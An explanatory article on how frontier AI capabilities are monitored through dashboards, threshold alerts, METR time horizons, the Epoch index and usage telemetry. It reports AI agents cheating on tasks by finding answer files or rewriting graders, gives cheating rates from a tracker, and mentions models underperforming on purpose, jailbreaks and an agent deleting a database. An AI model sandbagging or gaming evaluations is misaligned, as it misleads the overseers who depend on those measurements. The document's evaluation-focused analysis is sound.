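# Capability dashboards and threshold alerts for monitoring deployed frontier AI models

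## What is monitored: models, deployed systems and their capabilities

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models track what those models can do, as do independent testers and government institutes. They run tests, study how people use the released products, and put the results on capability dashboards. These are regularly updated displays that usually show the results beside past values, human scores or limits fixed in advance. When a result crosses one of those limits, an alert goes out, and someone has to decide whether to test the model further, strengthen its safeguards or hold back a release.

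Software companies were monitoring their running systems long before this. According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the field was settling on common quality-assurance methods by 2008, but its tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI needs. A model's ability to break into a computer network is harder to measure than a server's response time, because the same model can appear incapable in one test and expert in the next.

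### Models and deployed systems

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its outputs. The developer then refines the model with smaller datasets and a system of rewards.

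The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems now in existence, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed threshold instead. It presumes that a model belongs to its most strictly regulated class if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The safety chapter in the EU's code of practice was written with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, its drafters doubted that the threshold, which had caught only a handful of models when the Act passed, would keep working.

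People use a deployed system, which combines a model with instructions, tools, filters, sampling settings (which control how much chance enters each answer) and serving hardware. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Some parts of a system add capabilities, while filters reduce the capabilities available to users. For example, scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and operate other programs, can turn a model that answers questions into an agent that works through a long task alone.

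Two companies can also serve the same model with noticeably different capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the EU, lists some of the causes. One provider may let the model take in less text at a time, or store its weights at lower precision to save money. Bugs and wrong settings in the serving software also impair performance. According to the guidance, such faults are hard to detect from average scores. Answers vary even with the sampling randomness set to zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. A score without a record of the model version, provider and settings is nearly useless for later comparisons.

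### Capability, propensity and observed performance

A capability is what a model can do when given good prompts, tools and funding, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise. Observed performance is what a model did in a particular test or period of use, and it reflects both capability and propensity.

Suppose a tester hands a model 100 programs with known flaws and asks for a working exploit for each, that is, code that uses the flaw to break in. The model could write 60 of them. Its developer has trained it to decline such requests, however, so it declines all 100 and scores zero. A much weaker model tries all 100, fails every time, and also scores zero. Roughly,

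$$\text{expected score} = \text{share attempted} \times \text{success rate when it tries}$$

which gives 0 × 0.6 for the strong model and 1 × 0 for the weak one. Now let an update loosen the strong model's refusals, so that it declines only 90 requests. If the ten it attempts are typical of the hundred, it will solve about six, and a chart of its scores will climb from 0 to 6 with no change in what the model can do. Anyone who reads that chart as growing skill has misread a change of propensity. A filter that blocks the finished code would produce a zero as well, this time with a model both able and willing.

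Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For capabilities they use a standard model from the theory of human testing, in which the chance of success on a task depends on the model's ability θ, the task's difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply the task separates strong from weak:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

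With *a* = 1 and an ability of 2, a model succeeds 88% of the time at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4. More ability always raises the chance of success, but too much of a propensity can lower it as much as too little. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model that is too risk-averse takes the $10 and one that is too risk-seeking takes the chance of $500, so both miss the best option. The chance of success is highest within a band of moderate risk aversion and falls on either side.

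They then wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that lack of ability would not determine the answers, and pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone. This is decent evidence that the two can be measured separately, but it covers only four fairly harmless traits, one of them a preference for red over blue. A willingness to write exploits is harder to measure with easy questions.

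There is some disagreement about what counts as having a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's average performance, across a range of similar questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need more training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks, because a single failure may come from a badly worded question or from software that misread the answer. Such averages help customers know what to expect, but they are less useful for studying danger, because an attacker can search for a prompt that works and keep using it. A model that writes exploits under one prompt in a thousand has the capability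 in the sense that matters for safety, if someone can find that prompt.

Propensities matter for safety in their own right. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice expects companies to examine a model's propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as its capabilities.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and elicitation

An evaluation is a structured test in which a model or deployed system is given a set of tasks and its performance is graded by a program that checks answers, a human expert, or a second AI model following written criteria. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice, automated comparisons with older models take days. Tests of a specific skill that experts consider a barrier to serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most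 demanding evaluations simulate a whole attack, with novices attempting the steps with and without the model's help. These simulations come closest to measuring how much the model would help a real attacker, but they require so many resources that running them for every model may not be feasible.

A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and standard scoring, so its results can be compared between models and over time. But because the tasks are fixed, a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models once they get nearly everything right, and a model trained on the questions will score higher than it would on new ones.

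Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Testers rewrite the prompt, add tools, allow longer reasoning or more attempts, or train the model further. The effect can be large. If a model solves a task on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, ten tries give it a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). To get past refusals, some developers keep test-only versions with reduced safety restrictions, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "low-refusal models". In the exploit example, such a version might score near 60 where the public one scored zero.

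Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five for exploration, most of the rest for tuning, and about 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. How much effort to put into elicitation is a matter of judgement. Industry testers usually try to match the resources a realistic adversary would use, which they can only estimate.

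### From a reading to a response

Monitoring turns such results into indicators, which are numbers measured repeatedly as proxies for a capability. Suppose a developer reduces a new model's refusals and gives it 200 exploit tasks, of which it solves 116. The dashboard shows this indicator as 58%, next to the previous model's 41%. The developer's experts have judged that a model scoring 75% would give real help to an unskilled attacker. That level of ability is the capability threshold, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Because safeguards take time to build, the developer has also set an alert threshold at 55%, which the new model has passed.

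The alert goes to the people responsible for acting on it. With 200 tasks, the statistical margin is about seven points either way, so the true rate may well be below 55%. A sensible early step is to retest more thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence for a model still in training. The developer immediately investigates a sharp jump in an indicator. If the investigation confirms the ability, the developer may tighten security for the rest of the training run, restrict access, or add safeguards before its own staff start using the model. An unexpectedly low score can also be a reason to investigate, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Many developers separate the people who run the tests from those who make the decision. In April 2025, some developers had begun to build real-time dashboards for this purpose, but these were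 not yet established practice.

Other readings come from telemetry, which is data recorded automatically from a deployed system, such as usage, task outcomes, errors and flags. A coding service might log how often the code it writes passes the customer's own checks. If the pass rate drops from 71% to 64% in a week, with an alert set at 68%, engineers will look for a faulty update. They will also have to check whether customers brought harder work that week, which is not a concern with a fixed set of test tasks.

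The last step of monitoring, responding to what it finds, is often the weakest. Practitioners at workshops that fed into the report by Rao and colleagues complained of a lack of guidance on what to do after monitoring detects an anomaly.

### Who reads the dashboard, and for what

Developers and governments want to know whether a model is nearing a dangerous ability, so they estimate the upper limit of what it can do by testing it with strong elicitation, usually with the safeguards off. A customer wants to know whether the service has changed or got worse. This requires testing the deployed system exactly as the customer receives it, with the same prompts and settings every time. Rao and colleagues split this work into checking that the system still works as intended and checking that the infrastructure delivers a consistent service. The public, investors and legislators mostly want to know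 how fast the whole field is moving, so they need scores that are comparable across companies and years.

One dashboard rarely serves all of these readers. If the developer of the exploit-writing model tightens its refusals, a security firm that pays to have its own software attacked will find the service useless, and a dashboard built for customers should show a steep fall. The developer's measure of capability and a chart of progress in the field should not change, because the model can still do everything it could do before.

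Standard advice on testing depends on who the results are for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants grading to be identical for every model, but it allows prompts to differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. A customer who changed the prompts between two readings, however, could not tell what had caused any difference in the results.

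### Why testing before release is not enough

Most evaluation still happens before a model is released, and even thorough, informative results can soon go out of date. Developers continue to train models after release and change the software around them, so the version in use may differ from the one tested a few months earlier. Users connect a model to tools that did not exist when it was tested. They also get better at using it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation methods often improve rapidly after a launch, and that abilities out of reach on the first day may become accessible months later. Someone may also combine the model with another that is strong where it is weak, which a test of either model alone would miss. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature partly because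 abilities depend on context, prompting and tools.

Frozen weights have a fixed capability, and only people's knowledge of it grows, but this makes little difference to a safety decision. The standard for prompting, equipping and funding a model well rises each year, and a developer who promised safeguards at a certain level of ability needs to know when users can reach that level, by whatever route. Some developers therefore leave room in their estimates for better methods, or treat a test result as valid only for a limited time and set a date for the next test.

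Repeated testing is most useful to those who can still change the system. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond to a bad result by adding a filter or withdrawing that version. Later tests of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can also reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. But downloaded copies cannot be recalled, and people can run them without sending the developer any telemetry.

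## Capability indicators and the dashboards that display them

A test run produces a table of successes and failures. To turn it into a point on a chart, someone has to choose the tasks, weight them and pick a scale for the vertical axis. The same results can produce a steep or a flat line depending on those choices. Three scales are common: the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, the length of the tasks it can complete (measured by how long they take humans), and an index that combines many benchmarks.

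### Scores against a human baseline

The simplest indicator is the share of correct answers, plotted with a horizontal line for human experts. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published its first monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025. It gave GPT-5 a score of 71.5 on a test about DNA and protein sequences, against 79 for human experts. Dividing one by the other puts the model at 91% of the expert level. In a multiple-choice test, though, part of both scores is luck, which testers can subtract:

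$$\text{relative score} = \frac{m-g}{h-g}$$

Here *m* is the model's score, *h* the human score and *g* the score from pure guessing. If guessing earned 25, GPT-5 would be at 46.5/54, or 86%. The baseline also depends on which experts the testers recruited, how long they had and whether they could look things up.

The human baseline on a dashboard is most informative while models score below it. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, reports that frontier models have now surpassed its expert baselines, which leaves no higher reference point to compare them with.

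Equal gains in percentage points can also hide unequal gains in the odds of success. A model that improves from 50% to 60% raises its odds from 1 to 1.5, while one that improves from 85% to 95% more than triples its odds, from about 5.7 to 19. The other two indicators use the odds, which remain informative for longer.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with readings up to May 2026, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

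The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them and times each attempt. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. METR then runs each model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

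The next step is to fit a curve. In METR's original method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set it out, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the human time *t* doubles:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

A larger α means a stronger model, and a larger β means that success drops off more sharply with task length. At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

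Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 20 at each of five lengths:

| Human time | Tasks solved out of 20 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 16 | 81% |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 4 | 19% |
| 1,024 minutes | 1 | 5% |

The best fit has α ≈ 4.30 and β ≈ 0.717, which gives a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. Setting the left side to log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 45 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

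If a model released six months later has a horizon of 256 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every three months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The earlier tasks had become too easy to support such a reading. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by spring the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

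### How to read a horizon

At a model's 50% horizon, much of the variation in success is between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, according to METR, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Assuming even odds on the mixed tasks, a second attempt would raise success from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if the odds were even on every task. No number of attempts would raise it above 67%.

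*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a horizon curve also cannot be used to tell whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, although it is often read that way. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, and therefore a half-life like a radioactive atom. Later fits suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. But if some tasks are hard for a model and others easy, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, so the average risk falls with length even if it is constant within every task. Finding out whether an agent becomes more or less reliable in its tenth hour requires studying repeated runs.

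Doubling times can also mislead, because the same doubling can reflect a large or a small gain in success rates. In the worked example, doubling the horizon requires success on 64-minute tasks to rise from 50% to 67%. With a much flatter curve, say β = 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52.5% is enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which is based on thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on ordinary job tasks, reports a doubling time of 2.7 months. For this reason, however, it uses the change in success rates as its preferred measure of speed.

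Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how task difficulty grows with the time humans need. Difficulty barely grows between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship is close to the straight line METR assumed, so the finding mostly affects older models.

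The human times are less reliable. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous analyst, calculated how uncertainty in these times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The post did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too. For now, the trend looks considerably more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate, which is a problem for a developer who wants to set a threshold at a fixed number of hours.

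Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to limitations that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He also calls the human sample small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because the chart consistently separates strong models from weak ones, but the gap between benchmark and workplace is real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, and 35% of those of four to eight hours.

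Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that success inside the company reaches 80% only for tasks of about 16 minutes, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections of METR's trend are more than 30 times higher. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, much like freelancers, while someone who knows the code may finish the same job several times faster. The kind of work also seems to contribute. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

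### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon needs a human time for every task, which most benchmarks lack. The research group Epoch AI does without human times in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of 41 benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, the method from human testing described earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. In the form developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

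$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability, *D<sub>b</sub>* the benchmark's difficulty and *a<sub>b</sub>* how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Epoch AI adds Bayesian statistics to show how uncertain the estimates are.

This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. In a hypothetical example, an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a steepness of 0.1 per point. Only Model X took both, so the comparison depends on its scores. It scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, which makes the hard one 20 points more difficult. Model W took only the easy benchmark and scored 50%, which places it 20 points below X. Model Y took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which places it 10 points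 above X. Y is therefore 30 points ahead of W, and the formula predicts that Y would score about 95% on the easy benchmark.

The fit determines only the distances between models, so Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 174 therefore does not mean that a model is twice as capable as one scoring 87. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch placed GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

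The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. At 16.4 points, it would double every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's current figure of 3.6. The agreement is encouraging, but it is hardly independent evidence because both indicators rely heavily on coding and other work that a program can check.

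Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where automatic checking makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

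### Dashboards for dangerous abilities and for cheating

METR and Epoch track general progress. Other public dashboards track particular hazards. Some of these measure what models can do, others what safeguards prevent, and others how models behave.

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score for each risk. The safety tests measure, for example, how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. The platform combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for models with high capability scores and low safety scores.

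A simple rule with this behaviour, used here only as an illustration, is

$$\text{risk} = \text{capability} \times (1 - \text{safety})$$

A model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 0.5 has a combined risk index of 30, and so does a successor with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 0.625. The unchanged index may be a fair summary for someone who asks the public chatbot for help, but it hides the entire increase in capability, from 60 to 80, that is available to an attacker with a working jailbreak.

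Concordia found that, over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyber attacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed consistently low in all four areas, although both were among the most capable at the time. They were also the only families that scored above 80 on every jailbreak test, so their low readings mostly reflected their safeguards. A line that tracks the highest value so far can never fall, even if every new model is safer than the last.

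SecureBio's dashboard reports models' capabilities separately from the effectiveness of their safeguards. It covers more than three years and nine companies, with over a dozen measures that range from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory know-how, to tasks for agents. A Bio Capabilities Index combines the capability results using Epoch's method. SecureBio runs every model in the same configuration, so the scores are better for ranking models than for estimating the most each can do.

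In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures the propensity of AI agents to cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating does not simply rise with ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two strongest models on Epoch's index. The rates also depend on how tempting the scenarios are, so Grok's result does not imply that half of its everyday answers are dishonest.

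Cheating can also distort capability indicators. A model that finds the answer file, or rewrites the program that grades it, gets credit for a task it could not do. If a model honestly solves 40% of tasks and successfully cheats on half of the rest, an evaluator who misses the cheating will record a 70% success rate. METR uses automatic filters and human reviewers to check for such runs before it publishes a result, which is one reason its results come out weeks after a model's release.

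| Dashboard | What it measures | Updates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Length of software tasks completed | When METR has tested a notable model | Many releases; most work that needs judgement |
| Epoch AI | General ability across 41 benchmarks | As new results arrive | Any separate reading for a dangerous skill |
| Concordia AI | Capability and safety in four risk areas | In periodic reports, the first for the third quarter of 2025 | In its combined index, capability behind strong safeguards |
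| SecureBio | Biological skills and safeguards | As new models and tests appear | Cyber attacks and other hazards |
| Gray Swan | How often agents cheat | Launched in December 2026 | What a model could do if it tried |

Even the fastest of these dashboards depends on someone getting access to a model and testing it. In May 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a result. A gap like this can mean that the evaluators had not had time to test a model. METR also withholds results for models that are not yet public, so the highest point on a public chart may not be the most capable model in existence.

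### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

On the logistic curve, scores near the top carry less information about improvement. An improvement that would lift a model from 50% to 73% on a test of medium difficulty adds only about 1.5 percentage points at 97.6%. That is less than one problem on a test of 50, so a single faulty question could hide it. The line on a dashboard flattens because the test has become too easy, but this looks like a slowdown in the model's progress, and an alert that requires another large jump in the score will never fire.

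Time horizons saturate less visibly. If a model solves nearly every task in the set, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends on a few failures. Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, used a cheaper method. It showed Claude Opus 4.7 a small sample of real human times, then had it estimate how long people would need. However, any systematic error in the model's estimates carries over into the horizons.

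Trend lines also break when the tasks change. Time horizons measured on METR's November tasks and on its older set aren't directly comparable, because a jump between them may come from the tasks. Epoch's method can link old benchmarks to new ones if some models get mid-range scores on both. If the old benchmark is already saturated when the new one arrives, only weaker models can provide that link, and the new benchmark may be too hard for them to score at all.

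### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. A model that would score 50% on a 200-question test without contamination will score 65% if it has memorised the answers to 60 of the questions, because it gets those 60 right and half of the other 140. The chart then shows a 15-point gain even though the model is no more capable. Published questions spread across the internet over time, so newer models are more exposed than older ones, and contamination can look like steady progress.

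Testers can write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the model's scores on the two sets. In the example, the model would score 65% on the old set and 50% on the new one. Testers can also keep the tasks secret. METR runs open models only through providers that agree not to retain its data, because a leaked task is no longer much use.

A developer can also inflate an indicator by training a model heavily on tasks like those in the benchmark, even if no questions leak. Fresh questions will not expose the problem, because the model does get better at those tasks. But the wider ability that the benchmark was meant to measure may have improved much less. Nguyen and Fithian begin their checklist for judging a time horizon by asking whether the tasks are representative enough that solving them means the AI is capable in the intended sense. Hong's test of real work at Epoch is one attempt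 to find out.

### When one dangerous skill rises

A composite index that avoids both problems can still hide an important change. Suppose a company tracks the average of ten skills, each with its own test, and the average is 60%. An update raises the model's score on writing exploits from 20% to 65% and lowers its score on each of the other nine tests by five points. The average is still 60%. If the other nine scores had held steady, the average would have risen by 4.5 points. With 41 tests instead of ten, it would have risen by only 1.1 points, which would be unlikely to prompt a review.

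Epoch's index is more sophisticated than an average, but it also gives each model a single capability number. This works well for most comparisons because AI skills tend to rise together, but badly for models trained for one purpose, which are a plausible source of danger.

Once the index has estimated a model's capability from all its results, its formula can predict the model's score on each benchmark, and a dashboard can plot the difference between the predicted and actual scores. If the formula predicts a score of 25% on the exploit test and the model scores 65%, the 40-point gap will stand out even though the overall index has barely moved. A simpler way to show this is to plot a separate line for each dangerous skill, with its own alert threshold, but this requires someone to have thought of the skill beforehand and built a test for it.

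## What usage data reveal about a model's abilities

Customers give a deployed model more tasks, and stranger ones, than testers could include in any evaluation. Records of this use are good evidence that a model can do something but poor evidence that it can't. They also need careful interpretation, because a success rate can fall while the model improves.

### What deployed systems record

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The provider's log records the time of each request, the model version and every tool call, which is an instruction from the model to open a file or run a program. If the code then passes its tests, the log also records a task outcome. The time between the agent's start and stop shows how long it worked unattended. If the programmer interrupts to say that the agent is editing the wrong file, that counts as a user correction. An automatic classifier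 may raise a safety flag if the agent searches for passwords. If the agent deletes a customer's database, someone will probably write an incident report.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort such information into three kinds:

| Kind | Examples | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Volume of requests, use by industry and region, downtime | Companies that host models |
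| Application use | What people ask for, which tools the model can reach, feedback | Companies that build applications |
| Impacts and incidents | Injuries, thefts, near misses, effects on jobs | Affected people, the press, public databases, governments |

One proposal is for governments to link data on models, their use and reported harm, because a rise in reported harm is hard to act on until someone can connect it to a particular model and use. Of the three, data on application use come closest to showing a model's abilities. The volume of requests mostly shows how popular a model is.

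OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it has the whole record of its usage. When another firm builds a product on a rented model, the host still processes the requests, but the host's customers expect confidentiality.

Even a complete log rarely contains a verified outcome, so developers often have a model read the transcript and judge it. Anthropic compared such judgements with automatic telemetry in a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code. This confirms that the agent changed code in those sessions, but not that the code worked. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long the work of seven staff members would have taken without AI, but could check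 that model against only 34 known answers.

Incident reports are patchier still. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near misses. The difference matters for judging ability, because an agent that breaks into a server and is then cut off has shown the same skill as one that goes on to do damage. Yet no widely adopted system collects near misses with AI. Providers screen traffic with methods ranging from fast filters during a conversation to slower reviews of stored logs, but these miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

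### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

People type medical histories and company secrets into chatbots, and they send far too many messages for any staff to read. Anthropic's answer is a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe and that the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as what task the user wants done. It has instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software handles simple counts, such as the number of messages.
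2. A second program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard clustering method then groups answers whose numbers lie close together.
3. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
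5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose text still gives something private away.
6. The tool arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse as a map and colour by, for example, the share of refused requests.

A request to repair a named clinic's appointment calendar might thus end up in a group about debugging calendar software. Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The tool also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed.

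Researchers disagree about how private the summaries are. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from summaries that Anthropic was about to publish, and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that such layered protections carry no formal guarantee and that a determined attacker could still extract private information.

The minimum group size is a serious drawback for monitoring a model's abilities. The tool discards groups smaller than the minimum, so its summaries leave out the first user to get a model to do something new. A dangerous skill would appear in the summaries only after enough people had used it, unless a safety flag caught it earlier.

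The wording of the questions also affects the results. If a question asks for the problem in each conversation and doesn't allow "none" as an answer, the model will find a problem every time. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers about this and advises them to read the descriptions as interpretations. Anthropic withheld all answers to one question from a group at Oxford because it suspected that bad phrasing had made them misleading. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations.

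### How long agents work alone

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* used this tool to study how much independence people give to AI agents. Some of the data came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. The researchers timed each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, stops to ask something or is interrupted by the user. They also studied 998,481 single tool calls from the public API, through which other companies build on Claude. These calls cover a far wider range of work, but Anthropic can't reliably join them into sessions.

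The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if ability alone had driven it, the line would have jumped with each new model, so it also credits growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The chart shows a seven-day average, which would smooth out a jump, and users may take weeks to switch to a new model, which would smooth it further.

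Users supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude work without asking them to approve each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

A dashboard that counted those interruptions as failures would be misleading. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users stopped Claude because they already had enough to continue on their own.

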